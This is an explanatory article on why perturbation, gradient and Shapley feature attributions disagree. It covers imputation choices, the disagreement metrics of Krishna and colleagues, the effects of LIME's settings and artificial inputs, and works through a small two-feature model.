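# Why perturbation, gradient and Shapley explanations disagree, and how functional ANOVA relates them

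## What does a feature-based explanation claim about a model?

A feature-based explanation gives each input of a machine-learning model a number for how much that input contributed to the model's output. Researchers developed these explanations for black-box models, such as large neural networks and models that combine hundreds of decision trees. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that even when anyone can see such a model's parameters, the model performs too many operations for people to work out a feature's role by examining the parameters. People can still run the model on inputs of their choosing, or compute its derivatives, and draw conclusions from the results.

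Researchers have proposed dozens of feature-based explanation methods. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe that two methods applied to the same prediction frequently disagree about which features mattered most. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, and to see how, we need to specify exactly what each method's numbers refer to.

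A model F takes an input x = (x1, ..., xd) with d features and returns one number, F(x). A feature is one item of the input, such as a patient's age, an applicant's income, or one pixel of an image. If the model sorts inputs into several classes, F is the score of one class. The explained input (many papers call it the explicand) is the input whose prediction someone wants to understand. The number that a method assigns to a feature is that feature's attribution, and it can be positive or negative. In a credit model that outputs the risk of default, a positive attribution for income means that this applicant's income raised the estimated risk.

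An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs. Someone who has been refused a loan wants a local explanation, and US credit rules require the lender to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. An auditor who wants to know whether the same model relies on postcodes across all customers needs a global explanation.

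### Compared with what?

Attributions are easiest to interpret for a linear model, F(x) = β0 + β1·x1 + ... + βd·xd. The coefficient βi describes how strongly the output responds to feature i at every input, so it can serve as a global attribution. For a single input, βi·xi seems like the natural local attribution because it is the term that feature i adds to the sum.

Chen and colleagues point out that that product measures the feature's value against zero, which may have no particular meaning. They compare two equivalent linear models that make the same prediction for a man, where the first codes his gender as 0 and the second codes it as 1. With an all-zero reference input, his gender receives an attribution of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second.

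A fixed reference input of this kind is called a baseline, written b. Common choices are all zeros and the average of the training data. For image networks, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes a black image. Each of these choices is open to dispute, but some comparison is necessary. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once someone has specified what the input should have been instead.

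In credit decisions, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason an applicant is given. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit-bureau records and examined an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Against a broad sample of applicants near the passing mark, the delinquency contributed most to the score gap. Against passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most, although the model and the applicant's record had not changed. US regulators' guidance describes comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants, so a lender has some latitude in choosing the group.

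Once the comparison is in place, many methods satisfy a bookkeeping rule called completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference value. With φi for the attribution of feature i and a baseline b, the rule is

φ1 + φ2 + ... + φd = F(x) − F(b).

When the reference is a whole population instead of one input, the average prediction E[F(X)] replaces F(b). If a model predicts a 12 percent risk of default for one applicant and the average prediction across applicants is 5 percent, complete attributions add up to the difference of 7 percentage points, and some of them may be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader treat each attribution as a portion of the change in the output. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Sarpong and Commey consider it the closest thing the field has to a universal target,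 though some methods, such as the plain gradient, do not satisfy it. Completeness fixes only the total, so two methods can both satisfy it and still give the features quite different shares.

### Three families of methods

Perturbation methods alter one or more input features and record how the output changes. The review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that these methods need only the ability to run the model.

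Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output responds to a very small change in that feature. Computing these derivatives requires access to the model's parameters.

Shapley methods use a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. They average what a feature adds to different sets of other features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known Shapley method.

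These families overlap. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) cite the SHAP paper as an example of perturbation and describe a gradient as an infinitesimal perturbation. They also find that 26 existing methods, some local and some global, all work by simulating the removal of features and measuring the effect on the model.

### Leaving a feature out

One way to find out what income contributes to a prediction is to remove it and see what the model predicts without it. Most trained models, however, cannot accept an input with arbitrary gaps. A credit model that expects an income and a postcode needs a value for both before it can return a score. Removing a feature therefore means putting something in its place, and the rule for choosing the replacement is called the imputation.

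Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, write the result as a value function F_S(x). This is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known and the remaining features, −S, are imputed. If S contains every feature, nothing is imputed and F_S(x) is the ordinary prediction F(x). If S is empty, F_S(x) is the reference value from which the explanation starts. Methods look for the contributions of individual features in the sets between these two.

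Three imputations are widely used, and they differ in the following hypothetical example. A lender's model takes an applicant's yearly income and postcode and returns a score, which is higher for safer applicants. Half of all applicants live in the northern postcode and the other half in the southern one. The applicant whose score we want to explain earns 60,000, lives in the north and scores 700. With the same income and the southern postcode, the score would be 600. Suppose we treat the income as known and the postcode as unknown, so that S contains only income.

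**Baseline imputation** takes the missing values from the baseline:

F_S(x) = F(x_S, b_-S).

Here x_S stands for the known values of the explained input and b_-S for the baseline's values of the other features. If the baseline is an applicant from the south, the model receives an income of 60,000 and a southern postcode, and a single run gives F_S(x) = 600.

**Marginal imputation** averages over the values that the missing features take in the population, without regard to what is known about this applicant:

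F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X_-S)].

The capital X is a random draw, and E is the average over such draws. In practice, one takes the records of past applicants, sets every income to 60,000, keeps each person's postcode, runs the model on the altered records and averages the scores. Half the postcodes are northern, so F_S(x) is 0.5·700 + 0.5·600 = 650. This repeats baseline imputation with each past applicant in turn as the baseline. If several features are missing, their values come from the same person, which preserves the dependences among the missing features but not those between the missing features and the known ones.

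**Conditional imputation** keeps that link. It averages only over people who share the known values:

F_S(x) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

The vertical bar means "given that". If nine in ten of the applicants who earn 60,000 live in the north, F_S(x) is 0.9·700 + 0.1·600 = 690. Sudjianto and Burakov, who average in this way over credit records, explain that leaving a person's card debt unobserved means averaging over the debts of people whose other characteristics are the same. They warn that it is commonly misread as setting the debt to zero or entering a code for missing data. People who match exactly can be hard to find. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone else in a dataset will share, so in practice the conditional average has to come from near matches or from an additional model of the data.

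For one applicant and one model, the score without the postcode is 600, 650 or 690, so putting the postcode back raises it by 100, 50 or 10 points. The conditional figure is only 10 points because an income of 60,000 already makes a northern address likely. If income and postcode were independent, marginal and conditional imputation would agree.

Other removal rules include blurring part of an image and training a separate model for every set of features. In the literature, "interventional" usually means marginal, and "observational" means conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then approximated it with the marginal one, assuming for simplicity that the features are independent.

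All of these quantities describe the model, not what would happen to a person. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real feature of a person or object from the number that enters the algorithm, and they interpret marginal imputation as an intervention on that number alone. Moving to another town may well change someone's income, and perhaps their chance of repaying a loan. The calculation above leaves out such effects because it only replaces one entry in a record and runs the model again. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with real-world causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

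### A small model with an interaction

In most black-box models, a feature's contribution depends on other features, so the order and context of removal matter. A lender's model might, for instance, use the postcode only when income is low. A feature's main effect is what it contributes alone, and an interaction is what a group of features contributes beyond all its smaller subgroups.

The following model has two features and is small enough to check by hand:

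F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2².

The explained input is x = (1, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). Baseline imputation requires no data distribution, and four model evaluations cover every possible set of known features.

| Known features | Input to the model | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 2·0 + 0·0² | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 2·1 + 1·0² | 2 |
| x2 | (0, 2) | 2·0 + 0·2² | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 2) | 2·1 + 1·2² | 6 |

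The output at the baseline is 0 and the prediction is 6, so complete attributions for x1 and x2 must sum to 6. Changing x1 alone brings the output to 2. Changing x2 alone leaves the output at 0, because x1 is still 0 and so is the product x1·x2². Changing both brings the output to 6, which is 4 more than the sum of the two separate changes.

That 4 is the interaction, and both features contribute to it. It depends on x1 because x2 has no effect while x1 is 0. But once x1 is 1, changing x2 from 0 to 2 raises the output from 2 to 6. Completeness does not determine how to divide the 6 between x1 and x2, because any two numbers that sum to 6 satisfy it.

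## How much do the methods disagree in practice?

Completeness allows the methods to give different explanations, but this would matter little if their answers were similar for real models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) named the problem and tried to measure it.

### What counts as disagreement

They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through groups and mailing lists devoted to explainable machine learning, so these shares apply to people who regularly work with explanations, not to data scientists in general.

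The interviewees compared explanations by looking at which features came out on top (usually the first five to ten), in what order, and with what sign. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, with bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one and against it in the other. Differences in the raw values did not bother the interviewees much. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that these values are not directly comparable across methods, because some methods return the coefficients of a fitted linear model and others return shares of a prediction.

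Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six metrics. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations, where "top" means the largest attributions regardless of sign. The other two compare the order of a whole set of features that the user selects. On all six, lower values mean stronger disagreement. Take two hypothetical explanations of one credit score:

| Feature | Attribution in A | Rank in A | Attribution in B | Rank in B |
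|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Age | +0.30 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.20 | 3 | −7 | 1 |
| Postcode | +0.10 | 4 | +1 | 4 |

With k = 3 for the first four metrics and all four features for the last two, the results are:

| Metric | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations have in common | 3/3 = 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that they have in common with the same sign | 2/3 (income, debt) |
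| Rank agreement | Share that they have in common at the same rank | 1/3 (age) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that they have in common at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order | 0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that stand in the same relative order | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6·D/(n·(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Income and debt each move by two ranks, and the other two features keep the same rank. So D = 4 + 4 = 8, and the coefficient is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

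Two explanations can agree perfectly on one metric and not at all on another, so a figure for disagreement is hard to interpret without knowing the metric. Krishna and colleagues set their own cut-offs, counting disagreement as non-trivial when the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other five metrics is below 0.75.

### Six methods on tables and text

The experiments compared two perturbation methods with four gradient methods. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. KernelSHAP also runs the model on altered copies, but uses the outputs to estimate Shapley values. Among the gradient methods, Vanilla Gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, and SmoothGrad averages that derivative over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, and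 Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the explained input.

Two of the datasets were tables. One has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system, had rated as likely or unlikely to reoffend. The other, German Credit, has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree ensemble on each dataset. They applied the gradient methods only to the first two models, because they could not compute gradients for the trees.

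For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Feature agreement looked better, but with k = 5 it cannot fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five features drawn from seven share at least three. Picking features at random would give about 0.71 on average.

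On the tabular data, Vanilla Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input with Integrated Gradients, but pairs that crossed these two groups disagreed. The small model F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² helps show why. At x = (1, 2), its derivative is 2 + x2² = 6 for x1 and 2·x1·x2 = 4 for x2, so x1 ranks first. Multiplying each derivative by its feature value gives 6·1 = 6 and 4·2 = 8, so x2 ranks first, although both calculations are correct.

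Disagreement was stronger on text. An LSTM, a neural network that reads words in sequence, sorted sentences from news articles into four topics. Each word was a feature, and k was 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1.

Those two metrics are strict. If two explanations rank words in the same order, but one has an extra word at the top, every later word shifts down a place and rank agreement drops to zero. When Krishna and colleagues gave partial credit for nearby ranks on the COMPAS data, agreement rose. On text, the methods still disagree considerably under more lenient metrics. Gradient times Input and Vanilla Gradient, one of the better-matched pairs, shared 61 percent of their top words, compared with about 25 percent expected from random choices. Across all words, LIME's rank correlation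 with the other methods averaged 0.273 and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS because German Credit has more features, but their follow-up only partly supports this. Adding datasets with up to 128 features did not drastically change the overall level of disagreement, although LIME and KernelSHAP diverged further from the other methods on the largest one. Model complexity may also matter, since on both German Credit and COMPAS, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for the logistic regression.

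### Pixels and regions

On the image classifier ResNet-18, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 percent of their top features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, meaning their rankings were almost unrelated, and the remaining pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

The two comparisons used different features. LIME and KernelSHAP attributed the prediction to superpixels, connected regions of the image that a method keeps or removes as a whole, while the gradient methods attributed it to single pixels. An image contains far more pixels than superpixels, and neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so the exact order in which a method ranks them can be close to arbitrary.

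Suppose an image has four pixels, two showing a dog and two showing a sofa. One method gives the dog pixels scores of 9 and 1 and the sofa pixels 3 and 2. Another method gives the dog pixels 1 and 9 and the sofa pixels 2 and 3. The two methods rank the pixels in exactly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −1, but their totals for each region are identical, at 10 for the dog and 5 for the sofa. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier used the dog or the sofa would see no disagreement.

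The gap between 0.90 and 0.001 is poor evidence that perturbation methods are more consistent than gradient methods. Krishna and colleagues reported agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP only over regions, and agreement among the gradient methods only over single pixels, so the comparison changes both the methods and the granularity. LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related, which would help them agree on any set of regions.

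### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. In 68 percent of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers picked the cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how often explanations disagree in general. Their accounts of the selection also conflict. In the main text, they report choosing cases with high disagreement, but in the appendix, they report choosing the cases with the highest rank correlation.

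Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that included it, but chose Gradient times Input in only 7.0 percent of those that included it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data. Another 32 percent were that one explanation looked more plausible intuitively. Choosing on that basis is risky when checking a model for faults, because if the model relies on something it should not, an accurate explanation may well look implausible.

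Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, and five had no definite procedure (one wrote "no clear answer to me"). The other two used a measurement, such as how faithfully each explanation matches the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent of respondents use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

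### One method with different settings

Krishna and colleagues compared methods on one fixed model at a time and took enough random samples that more would not noticeably change the explanations. Outside such an experiment, attributions can also differ because someone changed a method's settings, random sampling left noise in the estimates, or the model changed.

Changing only the settings of a perturbation method can reverse its explanation. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, trained a neural network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images and explained it with a single perturbation procedure. The procedure replaces one patch of the image, runs the network again, and records how far the probability of water falls in the areas the network had marked as water, excluding the patch itself. The patch gets a positive score if the probability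 falls and a negative score if it rises. Schlegel and Hänsch varied the size and shape of the patches and used five rules for filling them.

One rule fills the patch with the lowest value in the image channel. Under this rule, almost every patch scored positive, and dry land scored higher than water. Calm water looks dark on radar, so the rule in effect adds false water to the land. A second rule fills the patch with the average value of everything that is not water. A third shuffles the pixels inside the patch. It mainly highlighted shorelines, where shuffling mixes land with water. In scenes with narrow rivers, water scored negative under the second rule and mostly positive under the third. A reader would conclude from the second rule's map that the river hurt the network's prediction, and from the third's that it helped.

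Patch size also affected the scores. The largest patches, which were 128 by 128 pixels and covered a sixteenth of the image, produced higher scores than patches of 8 by 8 pixels. But they grouped a narrow river with its banks, so it was impossible to tell which of the two was responsible for the score. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite Pihlgren and Främling (2025), who found that how an image is divided and sampled can affect explanations more than the choice of attribution method.

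The flood study covers one network and one task, and it compares the maps by eye and by plotting scores against distance from the shoreline. It gives no agreement scores like those above, so it shows that settings can change an explanation's meaning but not how often they do.

Schlegel and Hänsch also give an example of explanations that agree but are wrong. They filled image patches with the background average, with a random value typical of the surroundings, or with a patch from another image, and the three rules produced similar maps. Most of the dataset is dry land, so all three rules usually put land where the patch had been. They then tested the maps by deleting the highest-scoring regions first and tracking the quality of the network's flood map. In the scenes where all three maps ranked land above water, quality declined only mildly until the deletion reached the water, so all three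 had missed what the network depended on most.

That test also needs its own rule for replacing deleted regions. When the researchers first replaced regions with random noise, the network labelled them as water whatever they had contained, so the researchers had to switch to filling water with average land and land with average water. The test's result for the three maps is therefore only as reliable as its replacement rule. But the maps were clearly similar because they shared a way of filling patches, and counting that similarity as independent confirmation would have been a mistake.

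### Sampling noise and different models

Sampling noise is the easiest of these causes to reduce. Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so two runs on the same input can give slightly different attributions, and taking more samples reduces the difference.

SHAP attributions can also differ between models that predict the same class. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP attributions two models at a time, using only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8 percent of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, although only 8.0 percent shared none of them. For COMPAS defendants whom both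 the logistic regression and one of the tree ensembles rated as high risk, the top feature was age for the regression and prior convictions for the ensemble.

Noise accounts for little of this disagreement. Repeated runs of KernelSHAP on one model had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. However, Thackshanaramana used an exact algorithm for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so differences between the two kinds of model may partly reflect the software. Pairs of tree ensembles do not have that problem, and their rank correlation still averaged only 0.676.

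In these results, models that make "the same prediction" can still differ, because the phrase means only that they predict the same class. One model might put a defendant's risk at 55 percent and another at 95 percent, and both would count as predicting high risk. Because SHAP attributions satisfy completeness, their totals would usually differ between the two models. Even if both models gave a defendant the same score, a change in age could affect their scores quite differently, so two conflicting attributions can both be accurate, each for its own model.

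Conflicting attributions cannot be reconciled this way when they explain the same model and sampling noise is negligible. The conflict must then come from what the methods compute and from the settings people choose for them, and an account of perturbation, gradient and Shapley explanations has to explain both.

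## What do perturbation methods measure when they remove a feature?

The simplest perturbation method, occlusion, changes one part of the input and keeps everything else. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for images in 2014. As Schlegel and Hänsch describe the procedure, it moves a grey square across the picture, runs the classifier at each position and records how far the class score falls. The grey serves as a baseline value, so occlusion uses baseline imputation. For a table of features, the equivalent is

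F(x) − F(x with feature i set to b_i).

In the model F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2², removing x1 from the input (1, 2) leaves (0, 2), where the output is 0. Occlusion therefore gives x1 an attribution of 6 − 0 = 6. Removing x2 leaves (1, 0), where the output is 2, so x2 gets 6 − 2 = 4. The two attributions sum to 10, although the prediction is only 6 above the baseline.

### Adding a feature or removing it

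ArchAttribute, which Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2020, also uses baseline imputation but works in the opposite direction. It starts from the baseline, inserts the explained input's values for a feature or group of features S, and records how far the output rises:

F(x_S, b_-S) − F(b).

Adding only x1 to the baseline (0, 0) raises the output to 2, and adding only x2 leaves it at 0. These attributions sum to 2, which is less than 6.

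| Procedure | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the baseline | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove one feature from the full input | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 10 |

The difference comes from the interaction of 4, which appears only when both features have their values from the explained input. Adding a single feature never produces it, so the first procedure leaves it out. Removing either feature eliminates it, so the second procedure counts the full 4 once for x1 and again for x2. It would count an interaction among three features three times. Fumagalli and colleagues call the result of adding a feature its pure effect and the result of removing a feature its full effect.

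Removing features doesn't always give larger attributions than adding them. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 if an applicant has savings, a guarantor or both, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, adding either one to a baseline with neither raises the output by 1, so the attributions sum to 2. Removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, so both get 0. The interaction is −1 because the two features are redundant. Someone who saw only the occlusion result might conclude that neither feature mattered.

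The two directions can even give effects with opposite signs. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the score by itself (a negative pure effect) and raised it in the whole sentence (a positive full effect), which makes sense for a word that introduces a contrast.

PredDiff (prediction difference analysis) removes features from the full input, like occlusion, but Fumagalli and colleagues class its imputation as conditional. It replaces a feature with values that are plausible given the rest of the input, then subtracts the average of the resulting predictions from the original prediction. In the earlier lending example, PredDiff would give the postcode 10 points, while occlusion with a southern baseline would give it 100. Schlegel and Hänsch describe two ways of drawing the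 replacements for images. One samples values from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels. The other takes patches from the same position in other images, which ignores the surroundings and so is closer to marginal imputation.

### Varying a feature over its range

Replacing a feature with a single value shows little about how the model responds to other values. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's output for one input as the chosen feature varies over its whole range and the other features stay fixed. With x1 fixed at 1, the ICE curve for x2 in the small model is 2 + x2². It rises from 2 at the baseline value of 0 to 6 at the actual value of 2, and the difference of 4 is the occlusion result. Fumagalli and colleagues accordingly class ICE with occlusion, as a full effect with baseline imputation.

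A partial dependence plot shows the average of the ICE curves for a whole dataset. For each value v, it sets the chosen feature to v in every record, runs the model and averages the outputs:

E[F(v, X_-i)].

This is marginal imputation with only feature i known, so the plot shows how the pure effect varies over the feature's range. (The M plot, a conditional variant, averages only over records in which the feature really has a value near v.)

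The average can hide an interaction. For x2 in the small model, the partial dependence is E[X1]·(2 + v²). If x1 is 1 in half the records and −1 in the other half, E[X1] is 0 and the plot is a flat line, even though x2 affects every prediction. The ICE curves bend upwards for half the records and downwards for the rest, so they cancel in the average.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) changes many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for text and images. The procedure has five steps:

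1. Divide the input into components that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image. In the explained input, all of them are on.
2. Create altered copies by choosing at random how many components to keep and which ones. In an image, the other superpixels turn grey, and in a text, the other words disappear.
3. Run the model on every copy z.
4. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the explained input x. This formula is the proximity kernel, and σ is its width. A narrow kernel gives distant copies almost no weight.
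5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising the sum of π(z)·(F(z) − g(z'))², where z' lists which components are on. To keep the explanation short, g may use at most K components. Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, selects them, and a least-squares fit determines their coefficients.

The coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on unseen posts. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are message header words unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The explanation revealed this fault in the data, which was not apparent from the classifier's accuracy.

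A simplified version of LIME, applied to the small model, shows what LIME's coefficients measure. In this version, the four combinations of known features occur equally often among the copies, and the linear model may use both features. Each copy starts with a weight of 1, which the kernel multiplies by a number q for every feature that is off. The kernel is wide when q is near 1 and narrow when q is near 0. The least-squares coefficients are 2 + 4/(1 + q) for x1 and 4/(1 + q) for x2.

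| Kernel | q | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 7.33 |
| Narrowest | close to 0 | close to 6 | close to 4 | close to 10 |

The fraction 1/(1 + q) is the share of the total weight that falls on copies in which the other feature is on. A linear model has no interaction term, so the fit adds that share of the 4 to each coefficient. Each feature gets half of the interaction with the widest kernel. As the kernel narrows, copies missing more than one feature lose their influence on the fit, and LIME approaches occlusion.

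The kernel's width can also change a coefficient's sign. If x2 had a main effect of −3 as well as the same interaction, its coefficient would rise from −3 + 2 = −1 with the widest kernel to almost −3 + 4 = 1 with the narrowest. Fumagalli and colleagues say that their classification does not fully cover LIME because its coefficients depend on a distance in this way. KernelSHAP fits a very similar regression, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

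### How LIME's settings change its coefficients

For tables, the standard LIME software also cuts each feature's range into four intervals that hold equal shares of the data. To make a copy, it picks an interval at random for each feature and draws a value inside it. A component is on if the copy's value falls in the same interval as the original, so an explanation might be that an income between 40,000 and 60,000 raised the score. The copy's weight depends only on how many features have left their original intervals.

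*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what this version computes. As the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values. With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is the average output over copies in which the feature is in its original interval, minus the average over the remaining copies. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports similar behaviour for images, where a superpixel's coefficient is large when the model's output is much higher with that superpixel present.

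Any two inputs in the same intervals therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. This means LIME's linear model cannot match every prediction exactly, so completeness fails. Two very similar inputs on opposite sides of an interval boundary can also get quite different explanations.

The number of intervals also affects the coefficient. Suppose the model is F(x) = x, the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input to explain is x = 0.5. With four intervals, the input falls between 0 and 5, where the model averages 2.5. It averages −0.83 over the other three intervals, so the coefficient is 3.33. With five intervals, the input falls between −2 and 2, where the model averages 0. It also averages 0 over the other four intervals combined, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in an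 experiment with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four intervals to five brought all the coefficients close to zero. A software setting here determines whether the feature appears to matter, although an attribution near zero is not unreasonable for a value near the average.

When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a nonlinear model of wine data, the coefficients levelled off for wide kernels, but at least one changed sign as the width varied. They recommend a wide kernel and consider the software's default width satisfactory. A wide kernel makes the explanations more stable, but a very wide one gives every copy the same weight, so only the intervals then tie the explanation to the particular input.

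The coefficients in the wine experiment fell to zero for very narrow kernels. Garreau and von Luxburg present this as a general consequence of their formula, but a more likely cause is the software's penalty on large coefficients, which dominates the fit when nearly all the copies have almost no weight. The small model above has no such penalty, and its coefficients approach 6 and 4. For linear models, the formula in the same paper gives coefficients that do not depend on the kernel width.

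*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows how much LIME's coefficients depend on how the kernel defines distance. It explains the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, which ignores eight other features, using a version of LIME that measures ordinary distance between values instead of counting intervals. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients of x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared, although the model depends on x2 as strongly as on x1. The researchers' later analysis found that the width cannot cause this for a linear model under the standard weights.

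Random sampling adds further variation. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives distant copies less weight. But when the kernel is narrow, fewer copies meaningfully affect the fit, and the theoretical guarantee in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* requires far more copies to be sampled.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much repeated explanations vary for a random forest that predicts whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Across 120 people, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. But the comparison favours KernelSHAP, which used about 60,000 altered inputs per explanation (1,500 combinations of features with 40 background records each), while LIME used 5,000. Patel also replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket before it reached the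 model. In four of six versions of this test, LIME's attribution for age changed no more than it did when Patel ran LIME again, so a single LIME run would be poor evidence of a change of that size.

### Inputs unlike any data

All of these procedures can run the model on inputs that would never occur in practice, such as a photograph with a floating grey square. LIME's software for tables draws each feature independently, so a copy may combine an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job. Patel notes that LIME can create a person with two occupations or none if the data store occupation as a series of yes-or-no columns. Training does little to make a model behave sensibly on such inputs. Schlegel and Hänsch report the objection of Bluecher and colleagues (2024) that the prediction may then change because the input is artificial, not because evidence was removed.

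The small model shows how serious this can be. Suppose x2 is exactly twice x1 in all the data, and compare F with a second model:

G(x1, x2) = x2 + x1·x2².

F and G agree on every realistic input, including (0, 0) and (1, 2), so no test on real data could distinguish them. They differ on the artificial inputs: at (1, 0), F outputs 2 and G outputs 0, and at (0, 2), F outputs 0 and G outputs 2. Occlusion therefore gives x1 and x2 scores of 6 and 4 for F but 4 and 6 for G, so the top feature changes from x1 to x2. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that people can deliberately build a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves harmlessly on artificial ones, so that LIME and SHAP make it look fair.

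One response is to fill the gaps more plausibly. Bluecher and colleagues compared ways of filling occluded regions by how confident the model remained in the original class, assuming that artificial-looking inputs lower confidence. But confidence can also stay high because the filling method restores the missing evidence. If it redraws a dog's missing ear, the model stays confident and the ear seems unimportant. Even real image content can make an input implausible. In the flood study, Schlegel and Hänsch judged that patches from other images moved the input further from normal data than any other filling rule they tried.

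Conditional imputation avoids impossible combinations in principle, but it could not distinguish F from G even with perfect estimates of the conditional averages. When x1 = 1, x2 must be 2, so removing either feature changes nothing, and both features get an attribution of 0 in both models.

The other reply is to accept the artificial inputs and treat the result as a description of what the model computes on them. F and G are different functions, so it is correct for occlusion to give them different attributions. An engineer who expects unusual inputs after deployment needs to know about that difference, and so does an auditor who must find out which columns a program uses. A doctor who wants to know which symptoms carry information about a disease doesn't need to know about it, because F and G would be equally informative about every real patient. Patel cites earlier work that describes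 this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", with neither option right for every purpose.

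## How does the Shapley value divide a prediction among features?

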